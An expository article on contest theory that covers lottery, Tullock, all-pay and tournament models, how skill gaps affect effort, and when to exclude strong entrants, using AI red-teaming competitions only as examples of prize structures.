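# Handicaps and skill brackets in contests between unequal participants

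## Contests, effort and the ways skill can differ

In economics, a contest is a competition in which entrants spend effort they cannot recover for a chance at a prize. Losers do not get back the money they spent on an election campaign or the time they spent training for a race. In *Strategy in contests*, Konrad gives litigation, research races, promotions within firms, marketing, military conflict and sport as examples. Contest theory is the part of game theory concerned with predicting how much effort entrants will make. Much of it concerns entrants of unequal skill, because a gap in skill can change how hard both the strong and the weak try. Organisers can respond to the gap with handicaps, head starts, separate brackets, limits on entry or a different division of the prize money.

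A recent example of a contest with a very mixed field is CrowdStrike's *Agents of Chaos*, an online game that ran from August 31 to September 29, 2026. Players tried to manipulate AI agents into breaking their rules. CrowdStrike, a security company, billed the game as a red-teaming competition, a contest that pays participants for exposing such failures so that someone can fix them. Anyone who could type was welcome, but the hardest levels were meant to challenge the best red teamers in the world. The game had three acts, with prizes of $10,000, $20,000 and $70,000, and the top scorer in each act took the whole prize.

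Skill in such a field can vary enormously. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that in another security contest, 85% of the entrants with no expertise in either AI or this kind of competition completed at most one challenge. A beginner like that has practically no chance of winning $70,000 and may realise this early on. An expert who sees that the field is mostly beginners may stop well short of their best. The organiser cannot order either of them to try harder. It can only decide who may enter, how scores turn into prizes, and how large each prize is. It has to make these choices so that self-interested entrants supply what it wants.

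### The parts of a contest

Effort is whatever an entrant gives up to compete, such as hours, money or years of practice. Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, points out that an observer of a real contest sees only performance, which mixes effort with ability and luck. This is one reason so much of the evidence comes from laboratories, where the experimenter can record effort directly. The prize need not be cash. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) also counts skill points and reputation as prizes, and gives each contestant their own value for winning.

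Write *e* for a contestant's effort, *v* for the value of the prize to that contestant, *c* for the cost of the effort and *p* for the chance of winning. The contestant then wants to make this as large as possible:

expected payoff = *p* × *v* − *c*

Contestants bear the cost of their effort whether they win or lose. Each contestant's chance of winning, *p*, depends on everyone's effort through a rule called the contest success function. In *Heterogeneity, leveling the playing field, and affirmative action in contests*, Chowdhury, Esteve-Gonzalez and Mukherjee (2022) require only that more effort never hurts a contestant's own chance or helps a rival's, and that the chances add up to one.

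Each contestant's best level of effort depends on what the others do, so models usually predict behavior by finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no contestant could do better by changing only their own. The standard models also assume that contestants are risk-neutral (they value a 50% chance of $100 at $50) and know how good their rivals are.

### Three models

In a lottery contest, each entrant's chance of winning equals his or her share of total effort. With two entrants:

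*p*₁ = *e*₁ / (*e*₁ + *e*₂)

Someone who supplies 60 of the 100 hours wins with probability 60%, as if each hour earned one raffle ticket. Mealem and Nitzan, in *Discrimination in Contests*, also interpret *p* as a contestant's share of a prize that the designer can divide. For example, a city might split a development project between two builders in this way.

Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, a month-long competition backed by the British government's AI security institute and three AI companies, used the share-out version for part of its prize money. It divided pools of $15,000 in proportion to breaks, where a break was one accepted demonstration that a system had failed. If participants found 3,000 breaks between them, each break would be worth $5. This fits the formula well but not perfectly, because a participant could score only once for a given behaviour on a given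 model and so could not keep increasing their share indefinitely by putting in more hours.

The ratio may look like an arbitrary choice. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya sort the theoretical foundations of contest success functions into four types, and the ratio form can come out of all of them. It is also easy to make harsher. Raise each effort to a power *r* before taking shares, and the result is the general Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock:

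*p*₁ = *e*₁ʳ / (*e*₁ʳ + *e*₂ʳ)

At *r* = 1 this is the lottery contest, and a contestant who puts in 60 units of effort against an opponent's 40 has a 60% chance of winning. With the same efforts, the chance rises to 69% at *r* = 2 and 98% at *r* = 10.

Let *r* grow without limit and the lottery contest turns into the all-pay auction, which the highest effort wins for certain:

*p*₁ = 1 if *e*₁ > *e*₂, ½ if they are equal, and 0 if *e*₁ < *e*₂

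The name comes from a type of auction in which the losers also pay their bids. *Agents of Chaos* was close to this, since a player who finished one point behind the leader in an act got nothing, but the score depended on skill and efficiency as well as time.

The noisy tournament puts luck in a different place. Lazear and Rosen (1979), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, assume that each contestant's output is effort plus a random amount, and that the higher output wins. The first contestant's chance is then the probability that his or her lead in effort is larger than the rival's lead in luck:

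*p*₁ = Prob(*e*₁ + luck₁ > *e*₂ + luck₂) = *G*(*e*₁ − *e*₂)

Here *G* is the cumulative distribution of the difference in luck. Lazear and Rosen's prototype is the tennis match, in which the winner's and loser's prizes are fixed in advance and the margin of victory earns nothing. They wanted to apply the model to firms. A vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, although skills do not grow that quickly. Lazear and Rosen explain the jump as a prize meant to make all the vice-presidents, and those below them, work for it. In their version *e* stands for skill acquired beforehand rather than exertion on the day, but the algebra is the same.

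Sheremeta treats the three models as special cases of a single one, with one parameter for how much luck affects output and another for how sharply output decides the prize. In the lottery contest, luck doesn't affect output, and higher output improves the chance of winning without guaranteeing it. In the noisy tournament, luck does affect output, and the highest output wins, as in the all-pay auction. As a result, only the ratio of efforts matters in a lottery contest, so 600 hours against 400 gives the same odds as 60 against 40. In a noisy tournament the difference matters, so a lead of 200 hours is much safer than a lead of 20.

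### Two equal contestants and a prize worth 100

Suppose that two equally skilled people compete for a prize worth 100 to each, and that a unit of effort costs 1.

In the lottery contest, the first contestant maximises 100 × *e*₁ / (*e*₁ + *e*₂) − *e*₁. One more unit of effort adds 100 × *e*₂ / (*e*₁ + *e*₂)² to expected winnings, so the contestant keeps adding effort until that gain falls to 1, the cost of the unit. The two contestants are alike, so both choose the same effort *e*. The condition becomes 100 / (4*e*) = 1, and each spends 25. Each wins half the time, for an expected payoff of 25. Neither can do better by changing effort alone. Against a rival who spends 25, raising effort to 35 lowers the expected payoff to about 23, and cutting it to 15 lowers the payoff to 22.5.

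The all-pay auction has no equilibrium in which each contestant chooses a fixed effort. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to both. If one contestant were sure to choose an effort of 40, the other would choose 41 and win, the first would then prefer 42, and so on up towards 100. Once one contestant's effort is close to 100, the other does best to choose zero, and the first is then wasting nearly all of that effort. In equilibrium each contestant instead picks an effort at random, with every level from 0 to 100 equally likely and an average of 50. Against such a rival, an effort of 30 wins 30% of the time and an effort of 80 wins 80% of the time, so the expected winnings always equal the effort and no level is better than another.

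Total effort is therefore 50 in the lottery contest and averages 100 in the all-pay auction, which agrees with Chowdhury and colleagues' general formulas. The auction's stricter rule doubles the effort the designer gets, but it leaves the contestants with no net gain on average, because their combined effort averages the full value of the prize.

For the noisy tournament, the condition that Lazear and Rosen derive is:

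marginal cost of effort = (winner's prize − loser's prize) × *g*(0)

The term *g*(0) is the probability density of the contestants having equal luck, and it measures how often a little extra effort would change the result. The prizes affect effort only through the spread between them, while their level affects whether people enter. Suppose the spread is 100, an effort of *e* costs *e*²/100, and each contestant's luck follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 40. Each then chooses an effort of about 35. Doubling the standard deviation halves effort to about 18, although a designer could undo this by doubling the prize spread. With very little luck the calculation breaks down, as Lazear and Rosen found, because the contest is then almost an all-pay auction and likewise has no stable levels of effort for the contestants to settle on.

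The predicted level of effort, such as the 25 here, is not very reliable. Across 30 laboratory experiments on lottery contests, Sheremeta found average effort 72% above the prediction, which here would mean about 43 each. In some experiments the average participant lost money. This seems to be partly because people like winning. When Sheremeta ran a contest for no prize at all, some participants still paid to be the winner, and the same people spent more when there was money at stake. Predictions about direction have done better. In the laboratory, as in the theory, effort rises with the prize and falls as luck matters more, and a designer mostly needs predictions of this kind.

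### What makes one contestant stronger

Chowdhury and colleagues describe three ways to represent greater skill in these models. The stronger contestant may have a lower cost of effort, place a higher value on winning, or be more effective with the same effort. An experienced red teamer might find an hour of probing less tiring than a novice does, have a reputation that depends on the result, or accomplish more in that hour.

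These sound like different things, but the first two are the same thing in the mathematics. Take a contestant for whom the prize is worth 100, and double the cost of effort:

100*p* − 2*e*

Now leave the cost alone and halve the value of the prize:

50*p* − *e*

The first expression is twice the second for any *p* and *e*, so the same effort maximizes both. In a lottery contest against a rival whose effort is 25, the best reply is about 10.4 in both cases. The rival has no reason to act differently either, since only effort enters the contest success function. The argument requires risk neutrality, because a contestant who dislikes risk may well treat a smaller prize and a harder task differently.

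Effort that counts for more takes one further step. If a contestant's effort counts double, the chance of winning a lottery contest becomes 2*e*₁ / (2*e*₁ + *e*₂). Call 2*e*₁ the contestant's points. Each point now costs half a unit of effort, so this is a contestant with halved costs who competes in points. The odds come out the same, but the hours do not, because 10 hours now produce 20 points. Two designers could watch the same contest and disagree about total effort if one counted hours and the other counted points. (A handicap works on this quantity, by multiplying scores.)

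The equivalence is handy, and most of the theory uses whichever version has the easiest algebra. But it can mislead about which contestant is stronger. Chowdhury and colleagues cite an argument by Epstein and co-authors that placing a high value on a cash prize may be a sign of poverty. A student with no income may want $10,000 far more than a senior engineer does, and the student would then be the favourite in a model that represents skill as value.

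A single number is also too simple a measure of a person's skill. In the security contest above, 64% of the entrants who knew little about such competitions but a lot about AI reached intermediate to high scores. Any rule that treats people according to their skill needs information about that skill, but organisers can't always tell in advance who is good. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the top performer on Gray Swan's original public platform was a lawyer from Melbourne.

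### What the designer wants

Most of the theory assumes that the designer wants as much total effort as possible. That is a convention, and a designer may reasonably want something else:

- **Total effort**, the sum of what everyone puts in. This suits a sports league or a school, where the work of those who finish in the middle has value too.
- **Highest effort**, the best single performance. A firm that holds a design competition will build only one of the designs.
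- **Picking the ablest.** A recruiter cares about who wins, and hardly at all about how tired the candidates are afterwards. Gray Swan offered fast-tracked job interviews to the ten participants with the most breaks.
- **Many different contributions.** A developer who already has one example of a failure learns little from nine copies of it.
- **Wide participation.** *Optimal Prize Design in Parallel Rank-order Contests* (2025) lists studies in which the designer maximises the number of entrants, or the number who reach some minimum effort.

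In some contests, less effort would be better. Chowdhury and colleagues give the example of elections, where the designer may want to keep spending down.

These aims can call for different rules. *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (2025) shows that a designer who chooses whom to admit and how to divide a fixed budget gets the highest individual effort by admitting two contestants and giving everything to the winner. This rule does not carry over to total effort, which can rise or fall as more contestants are admitted. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (2026) shows that in large contests among equals, a designer who wants the most total effort should set a threshold and award the prizes at random among those who clear it, even if effort is perfectly visible. A designer who cares only about the winners' effort has no such reason to use a lottery.

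Even in the example with two equal contestants, the rule that produces the most effort may not be the best one for keeping entrants. The all-pay auction yields twice the total effort of the lottery contest, and its highest effort averages 67 against 25. But its entrants make nothing on average, and an organiser who needs the same people back next month may prefer the lottery, which leaves them 25 each. Keeping a pool of entrants is a current concern in red teaming. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the pool of people able and willing to attack frontier models has shrunk as the work has become more technical. A contest for only the two best attackers would not train new ones, and the company's relaunched platform now has beginner challenges that run even between major competitions.

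## How a skill gap changes effort when two people compete

Economists often argue that a skill gap makes both contestants try less, not only the weaker one. As Drugov and Ryvkin (2020) summarise the argument in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, the weaker contestant is less likely to win, gains less from an extra hour and so puts in fewer hours. The stronger contestant then eases off too, and total effort falls. Economists call a fall in effort due to a skill gap a discouragement effect, and a rise an encouragement effect.

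Each story is right in some models and wrong in others. Even within one model, the answer can depend on how the gap opens.

### Three gaps in a lottery contest

Take a lottery contest in which the prize is worth *v*₁ to the stronger contestant and *v*₂ to the weaker, and a unit of effort costs 1. As before, a higher value can stand for greater skill. Each contestant adds effort until one more unit brings in exactly 1 of expected winnings:

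*v*₁ × *e*₂ / (*e*₁ + *e*₂)² = 1

*v*₂ × *e*₁ / (*e*₁ + *e*₂)² = 1

Both left-hand sides equal 1, so *v*₁*e*₂ = *v*₂*e*₁. This means that the efforts are in the same ratio as the values, and someone who values the prize twice as much spends twice as much. Substituting this back into the two conditions gives:

*e*₁ = *v*₁²*v*₂ / (*v*₁ + *v*₂)²

*e*₂ = *v*₁*v*₂² / (*v*₁ + *v*₂)²

Total effort is then *v*₁*v*₂ / (*v*₁ + *v*₂).

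Suppose two equal contestants each value the prize at 100. We can create a gap by weakening one of them (100 and 50), by strengthening one of them (200 and 100), or by strengthening one and weakening the other so that the average stays at 100 (150 and 50). The table gives the resulting efforts and the average efforts in an all-pay auction.

| Prize values | Lottery: stronger | Lottery: weaker | Lottery: total | All-pay: stronger | All-pay: weaker | All-pay: total |
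|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 100, 50 | 22.2 | 11.1 | 33.3 | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 200, 100 | 44.4 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| 150, 50 | 28.1 | 9.4 | 37.5 | 25 | 8.3 | 33.3 |

In the lottery contest, each contestant spends 25 when both value the prize at 100. When the stronger contestant values it at 100 and the weaker at 50, both spend less than 25. When the values are 200 and 100, or 150 and 50, the stronger contestant spends more than 25 and the weaker spends less. Total effort rises only when the values are 200 and 100.

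A person who values the prize at 100 spends 25 against an equal. Against a rival who values it at either 50 or 200, they spend 22.2, so a mismatch in either direction lowers their effort by 11%. The rival who values the prize at 200 also spends 11% less than they would against an equal, 44.4 instead of 50.

A skill gap tends to reduce effort because an extra unit of effort raises a contestant's chance of winning the most when the rival is spending the same amount. If the rival spends much less, the contestant will probably win anyway. If the rival spends much more, an extra unit is a tiny share of the total effort and barely changes the odds.

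Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, call one half of this pattern suppression, meaning that extra effort by the person who is ahead makes the other's effort less effective. They show that every general Tullock contest has this property, whatever the value of *r*. Some real competitions may lack it. In a patent race with weak protection, for example, the leading firm's research may leak and make the trailing firm's more productive. Sorokin and Matros give their contestants equal costs, or costs drawn from the same distribution, so they do not directly test a known gap in skill. But their work suggests that some textbook results come from the choice of formula.

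### Why the stronger contestant never speeds up in an all-pay auction

In an all-pay auction, the weaker contestant will never spend more than *v*₂, the prize's value to them, because they would lose money even if they were certain to win. The stronger contestant therefore never needs to spend more than *v*₂ either, however much they value the prize.

Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, give the equilibrium. The stronger contestant picks an effort at random between 0 and *v*₂, with every level equally likely. The weaker contestant spends nothing with probability 1 − *v*₂/*v*₁, and otherwise picks at random from the same range. The average efforts are:

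stronger: *v*₂ / 2

weaker: (*v*₂ / *v*₁) × (*v*₂ / 2) = *v*₂² / (2*v*₁)

To check this, suppose the prize is worth 200 to the stronger contestant and 100 to the weaker. The weaker contestant faces the same odds as in the earlier match between equals, so every level of effort, including none, is again equally good. The weaker contestant stays out half the time, so the stronger one wins with probability ½ + *x*/200 by making an effort of *x*. That chance is worth 100 + *x*, so the net gain is 100 at every level of effort up to 100.

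The stronger contestant's average effort depends only on the weaker contestant's value. If the weaker contestant's value is 100, doubling the stronger contestant's value from 100 to 200 leaves that average at 50. If the stronger contestant exerted more effort, the weaker one would stay out, and the extra effort would be pointless, so the additional value becomes profit. If the weaker contestant's value is 50, the stronger contestant has less effort to beat and the average falls to 25, whether the stronger contestant's value is 100 or 150.

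In *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, Hillman and Riley (1989) used differences in how much people value political favours to explain why few actively compete for them, and why those who do spend little compared with what the favours are worth.

A large enough gap also eliminates the all-pay auction's advantage over the lottery contest in total effort. The two produce equal effort when the stronger contestant's value is about 2.4 times the weaker's. Above that ratio, the lottery produces more. With values of 150 and 50, for example, total effort is 33.3 in the auction and 37.5 in the lottery.

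These results assume that each contestant knows what the prize is worth to the other. *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests* (Kirkegaard, 2010) assumes instead that each knows only their own value for the prize and how likely each possible value is for their rival. Under this assumption, if one contestant becomes slightly stronger, both put in more effort on average.

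For example, suppose that each contestant's value for the prize is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Kirkegaard's formulas give an average effort of 16.7 each. If the top of one contestant's range rises to 150, the averages become 22.5 for the stronger contestant and 17.1 for the weaker. The weaker contestant's response depends on how much they value the prize. With a value of 50 they cut their effort from 12.5 to 10.6, but with a value of 100 they raise it from 50 to 60. They can still beat the stronger rival, but doing so takes more effort, which is worthwhile only if they value the prize enough.

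Kirkegaard found that the result holds however small the uncertainty is, as long as any value down to zero is possible, so the standard all-pay result looks fragile. However, Kirkegaard's result is for a case where one contestant gets stronger and the other gets no weaker. If the ranges instead run up to 150 and 50, the same formulas give average efforts of 16.1 and 7.5, and total effort falls from 33.3 to 23.6.

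### When both contestants cut back equally

In the noisy tournament, a skill gap has the same effect on both contestants. Suppose that skill adds *t*₁ units to one contestant's output and *t*₂ to the other's. An extra unit of effort by either of them shifts the difference in output by one unit, so it is worth the same to both. Each therefore satisfies the same condition:

marginal cost of effort = prize spread × *g*(*e*₁ + *t*₁ − *e*₂ − *t*₂)

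If both competitors have the same cost curve, they must choose the same effort. Their efforts then cancel out on the right-hand side, leaving *g*(*t*₁ − *t*₂). When luck follows a bell curve, this value is highest when their skills are equal and falls as the gap widens.

In the earlier numerical example, equally skilled contestants each chose an effort of about 35. A skill lead of 40 units, which is one standard deviation of each contestant's luck, lowers each contestant's effort to 27, and a lead of 80 lowers it to 13. With a lead of 80, the stronger contestant wins 92% of the time, so a little more effort from either contestant would rarely change the result.

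Efforts are also equal in a lottery contest if skill multiplies effort. March and Sahm (2016), in *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests*, set the stronger contestant's chance of winning at *t*₁*e*₁ / (*t*₁*e*₁ + *t*₂*e*₂). In equilibrium, for a prize worth *v* to each:

*e*₁ = *e*₂ = *v* × *t*₁*t*₂ / (*t*₁ + *t*₂)²

If the prize is worth 100, each contestant spends 25 on effort when they are equally skilled, 22.2 when one is twice as skilled and 18.75 when one is three times as skilled. March and Sahm explain that the stronger contestant can get the same chance of winning with less effort, while the weaker contestant gains less from each unit of effort.

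This is consistent with the earlier lottery results, in which the stronger contestant always put in more effort than the weaker, because those results measured effort in points rather than hours. If the prize is worth 100 to both contestants and one contestant's hours count double, both work 22.2 hours, which gives the stronger contestant 44.4 points and the weaker 22.2. Those are the efforts in the table for values of 200 and 100. Two equal contestants would have worked 50 hours in total and scored 50 points. This pair works 44.4 hours and scores 66.7 points, so the skill gap lowers total hours but raises total points.

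### Is discouragement the rule?

Surveys of contest theory have tended to treat a skill gap as something that normally discourages effort. Drugov and Ryvkin quote two of them. Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2015) present lower total effort as a finding of the theory, and Fu and Wu (2019) call it well known that a level playing field tends to strengthen competition. Chowdhury and colleagues likewise list low effort among the frequent results of unequal ability. Drugov and Ryvkin argue that the theory gives no general reason to expect lower effort, at least in one-off contests.

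Drugov and Ryvkin start with two equal contestants who become more skilled by the same amount. In the noisy tournament just described, their effort doesn't change, because only the difference between their skills matters. In a lottery contest where skill multiplies effort, the hours they work don't change either, because only the ratio of their skills matters. Drugov and Ryvkin say that these models have *relative types*. If skill instead means a higher value for the prize or a lower cost of effort, two strong contestants try harder than two weak ones, and the model has *absolute types*. Most changes in skill then alter both the gap and the overall level of strength, so the effect of one is easily mistaken for the effect of the other.

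With absolute types, Drugov and Ryvkin prove that total effort equals what two equal contestants would supply if their strength were some average of the actual pair's. The kind of average depends on the model. In a lottery contest where the two contestants value the prize differently, it is the harmonic mean of their values, 2 / (1/*v*₁ + 1/*v*₂), and total effort is half that mean.

A wider gap can therefore raise total effort, lower it or leave it unchanged. If the two contestants' values change from 100 and 100 to 150 and 75, the harmonic mean is still 100 and total effort stays at 50, although one contestant is now twice as strong as the other. Values of 200 and 75 raise total effort to 54.5, and values of 150 and 50 lower it to 37.5. One contestant becomes stronger and the other weaker in all three cases, so whether a gap reduces total effort in this model depends on what is held constant.

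Relative types avoid the problem, because equals supply the same total whatever their level of skill. The noisy tournament and the lottery with multiplied skill both show discouragement, but Drugov and Ryvkin also construct a model with relative types that does the opposite. The prize is worth 1, an effort of *e* costs ½*e*², and the first contestant wins with probability

*p*₁ = ½ + (*t*₁/*t*₂)*e*₁ − (*t*₂/*t*₁)*e*₂

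A skill advantage makes a contestant's own effort count for more and the rival's count for less. An extra unit of effort is worth *t*₁/*t*₂ to the first contestant, whatever the rival does, and its marginal cost is *e*₁. The first contestant therefore chooses *e*₁ = *t*₁/*t*₂ and the second chooses *e*₂ = *t*₂/*t*₁. Total effort is

*t*₁/*t*₂ + *t*₂/*t*₁

which is 2 for equals and 2.5 when one contestant is twice as skilled. The stronger contestant doubles their effort and the weaker halves theirs, just as one might have guessed before seeing any models.

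Drugov and Ryvkin restrict the variables to keep *p*₁ between 0 and 1, and at this cost of effort, a weaker contestant who was free to make no effort would do so. Raising the cost to 4*e*² fixes this for skill gaps of up to two to one. Every effort is then an eighth as large, but the total still rises by 25%. The model also assumes that the difference in luck follows a uniform distribution, so extra effort is as likely to change the result in an uneven match as in an even one. That cannot happen if each contestant's luck is drawn independently from the same distribution, because equal luck is then at least as likely as any other difference. I think the example proves that a skill gap can raise total effort, but is only weak evidence that this is common.

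The effect of a skill gap also depends on the shape of the cost curve. *Heterogeneity of Players and Aggregate Effort in Contests* (Ryvkin, 2013) studies small gaps that leave average ability unchanged, in contests where each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. Total effort rises with the gap if costs are not too steep, and falls if they are steep enough. This holds whether or not the contestants know each other's ability.

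A skill gap can raise or lower total effort, depending on how steeply the marginal cost of effort rises. In a simplified example, a gap raises the stronger contestant's gain from an extra unit of effort from 1 to 1.2 and lowers the weaker contestant's from 1 to 0.8. If the marginal cost of effort is *e*, their efforts go from 1 each to 1.2 and 0.8, and the total does not change. With a steeper marginal cost of *e*², they choose 1.10 and 0.89, and the total falls slightly because the steeper cost limits the stronger contestant's increase more than the weaker contestant's cut. With a flatter marginal cost of √*e*, they choose 1.44 and 0.64, and the total rises to 2.08.

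*Simple Equilibria in General Contests* (Bastani, Giebe and Gürtler, 2019) covers contests in which skill is uncertain. Two new employees, for instance, might know roughly how good each of them is but not exactly how well either will do the job. Bastani and colleagues prove that such a contest has an equilibrium in which both choose the same effort, even if everyone expects one of them to be much better. At that equilibrium, a little extra effort changes the result only when the two turn out to be equally skilled, so their incentive depends on how likely that is and on how much a little effort then adds to output.

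A wider gap in average skill can raise effort by making the two contestants more likely to be equally skilled. In one example, output is skill plus effort. One contestant's skill follows an exponential distribution with an average of 0.75, so it is more likely to be low than high. The other's is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1, so it also averages 0.75. Lowering that range by 0.0625 raises both contestants' effort from 0.499 to 0.543, because the second contestant's skill is then more often at levels that are likely for the first. Raising the range by the same amount creates an equally large gap in average skill but reduces both efforts to 0.46.

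Another of their examples is less convincing. Skill multiplies effort in this example, and increasing one contestant's average skill from 0.5 to 1.5 while the other's stays at 0.5 raises each contestant's effort from 0.38 to 0.47. But two equal contestants with the same total skill, so an average of 1 each, would both choose 0.53. The increase comes from the higher total skill, and the gap reduces it.

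### What survives

The discouragement effect still holds in some special but fairly ordinary cases. If contestants know each other's strength and the average prize value stays the same, a gap always lowers total effort in the standard lottery contest and in the all-pay auction. It also lowers total effort in the noisy tournament when both contestants' luck follows the same bell curve.

Drugov and Ryvkin accept that a model with discouragement may fit reality best, or that people may lose heart for psychological reasons that the models leave out. In March and Sahm's laboratory contests, for instance, only the weaker side clearly cut back. Drugov and Ryvkin do not oppose evening up a competition, which may be worth doing for fairness, but they object to the assumption that doing so never reduces effort. If that assumption were true, a designer would never have to choose between effort and fairness.

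Their argument is mainly about one-off contests. In a contest with several rounds, players who start out equal can become unequal. If the first to win three rounds takes the prize, a player leading two rounds to one can win the match in the next round, while the other player can only draw level and must then play another. The next round is worth more to the leader, so it resembles a single contest with unequal prize values. Konrad and Kovenock, whom Drugov and Ryvkin cite, found that if each round is an all-pay auction with no prize of its own, a player who falls behind gives up completely. Gelder found that the trailing player may instead make a last stand if losing the match carries a penalty and players give less weight to future payoffs.

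## Contests with many entrants, and when to exclude the strongest

Most contests have more than two entrants, and entrants rarely know exactly how good the others are. *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (Moldovanu and Sela, 2000) sets out a now-standard model of such contests. Each entrant knows their own skill and how skill is distributed among potential entrants, but not how skilled any particular rival is. The contest is an all-pay auction. A performance of *e* costs someone of skill *a* an amount *e*/*a*, so doubling a person's skill halves their cost for the same performance. In this section, performance, total effort and highest effort are all measured in points, not hours.

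### How performance depends on skill

With one prize worth *V*, the equilibrium performance of someone with skill *a* is:

*b*(*a*) = *V* × ∫₀ᵃ *x* *h*(*x*) d*x*

Here *h*(*x*) is the probability density of the strongest rival's skill. If *F*(*x*) is the share of people with skill below *x* and there are *n* entrants, all *n* − 1 rivals have skill below *x* with probability *F*(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹, and *h*(*x*) is the derivative of that probability.

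The formula comes from comparing someone of skill *x* with someone very slightly better. More skilled people perform better in equilibrium, so the second person also wins when the strongest rival's skill falls between theirs. The term *h*(*x*) measures how likely that is, and multiplying it by *V* gives the value of the extra wins. Multiplying by *x* converts that value into performance, because someone of skill *x* gets *x* points for each unit of cost. The two performances must differ by this amount, because with a smaller gap the first person would gain by copying the second, and with a larger gap the second would gain by copying the first. A person with no skill performs at zero, and the integral adds up the small steps from there to *a*.

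The formula can also be written without calculus. Performance equals the prize, times the chance of winning, times the average skill of the strongest rival in the cases where the contestant wins. Suppose that skill is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 and the prize is worth 100. With five entrants, someone of skill 0.8 wins 41% of the time, and their strongest rival then has an average skill of 0.64, so they perform at 100 × 0.41 × 0.64, or about 26. For any number of entrants the formula becomes:

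*b*(*a*) = 100 × (*n* − 1)/*n* × *a*ⁿ

With *n* = 2, this is Kirkegaard's example of two contestants whose values lie between 0 and 100.

If there are several prizes, each adds a term of the same kind:

*b*(*a*) = *V*₁ ∫₀ᵃ *x* *P*₁′(*x*) d*x* + *V*₂ ∫₀ᵃ *x* *P*₂′(*x*) d*x* + …

*P*₁(*x*) is the chance that someone of skill *x* comes first, *P*₂(*x*) is the chance that they come second, and a prime mark denotes the slope. The chance of coming first always rises with skill. The chance of coming second rises and then falls, because the most skilled people usually win. Adding a second prize therefore raises the performance of weak and middling entrants and lowers that of the very best. If costs are not proportional to performance, the right-hand side gives the cost an entrant would bear at a skill of 1, from which one can work out the performance.

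### What happens when more people enter

The table shows what the formula predicts if the field grows from five entrants to ten, with skill again spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a single prize of 100.

| Skill | Chance of winning, 5 entrants | Performance, 5 entrants | Chance of winning, 10 entrants | Performance, 10 entrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8% | 0.2 | 0.002% | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | 6% | 2.5 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
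| 0.8 | 41% | 26.2 | 13% | 9.7 |
| 0.9 | 66% | 47.2 | 39% | 31.4 |
| 0.99 | 96% | 76.1 | 91% | 81.4 |
| 1 | 100% | 80.0 | 100% | 90.0 |

The weakest entrants barely change what they do. They had almost no chance against four rivals and were already making little effort, so they have little to withdraw.

Entrants with a skill of 0.8 or 0.9 cut back sharply. They had a real chance of winning, and five more rivals make it much more likely that someone better has entered. When they win, their strongest rival is a little closer to them than before, which raises their performance, but the drop in their chance of winning has a much larger effect.

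Adding entrants barely changes the chance of winning for the very best, who are affected mainly by how close their strongest rival is. Someone of skill 1 always wins in this model, but the best of nine rivals has an average skill of 0.9, against 0.8 for the best of four. The person of skill 1 also has enough profit to spend more in response. With five entrants they spend 80 to win 100, and with ten they spend 90, giving up half their profit to stay ahead.

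Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015), in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, prove that the pattern holds for any smooth distribution of skill if costs are proportional to performance. They also find it in programming contests run by TopCoder. The "middle" group can be quite able. In the example above, performance falls most at a skill of 0.85, which is higher than that of 85% of the population, and only the top 2.3% perform better in the larger field.

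The designer still gains from the extra entrants. Average effort falls from 13.3 to 8.2, but with twice as many entrants, total effort rises from 66.7 to 81.8. The highest effort rises from 40 to 45 on average. Moldovanu and Sela note that with a single prize and costs proportional to effort, restricting the number of entrants never raises total effort in this model. Zhang (2023), in *Optimal Contests with Incomplete Information and Convex Effort Costs*, reaches a similar conclusion for costs that rise more and more steeply, if the designer can also choose how to award the prize money.

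### Excluding the strongest

The advice can be very different when contestants know each other's skill. In *Rigging the lobbying process*, Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993) considered a politician who wants to extract as much as possible from lobbyists competing for a favour. They found that the politician may do best by turning away the lobbyists who value the favour most. Economists call this the exclusion principle.

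If three contestants in an all-pay auction value the prize at 200, 100 and 90, the third stays out. The strongest contestant's effort is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, as it was with only two contestants. An effort of 30 by the third would therefore beat the strongest at most 30% of the time and return at most 27 on average. Any other positive effort would also lose money on average. The other two exert average efforts of 50 and 25, as before, for a total of 75.

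If the designer excludes the strongest entrant, the contestant with a value of 100 faces the one with a value of 90. Their efforts average 45 and 40.5, for a total of 85.5. The designer loses the 50 that the strongest entrant was contributing but gains 60.5 from the other two, because they are now in a close match.

Gale and Stegeman (1994), in *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions*, give the general formula behind these totals. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two highest values among those admitted:

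total effort = *x*₂ × (*x*₁ + *x*₂) / (2*x*₁)

Excluding the strongest contestant is worthwhile when they are far ahead and the next two are close together. If the second and third contestants have values of 100 and 90, the strongest contestant's value must exceed about 141 to justify exclusion. If the top two have values of 200 and 100, the third contestant's value must be at least 82.3.

A designer who will use only the best entry has less reason to exclude anyone. In the example, excluding the strongest contestant raises the average highest effort only from 58.3 to 58.5. If the third contestant's value is 85 instead of 90, exclusion raises total effort from 75 to 78.6 but lowers the highest effort from 58.3 to 54.5. A designer who is trying to identify the most able person cannot do so if that person is excluded.

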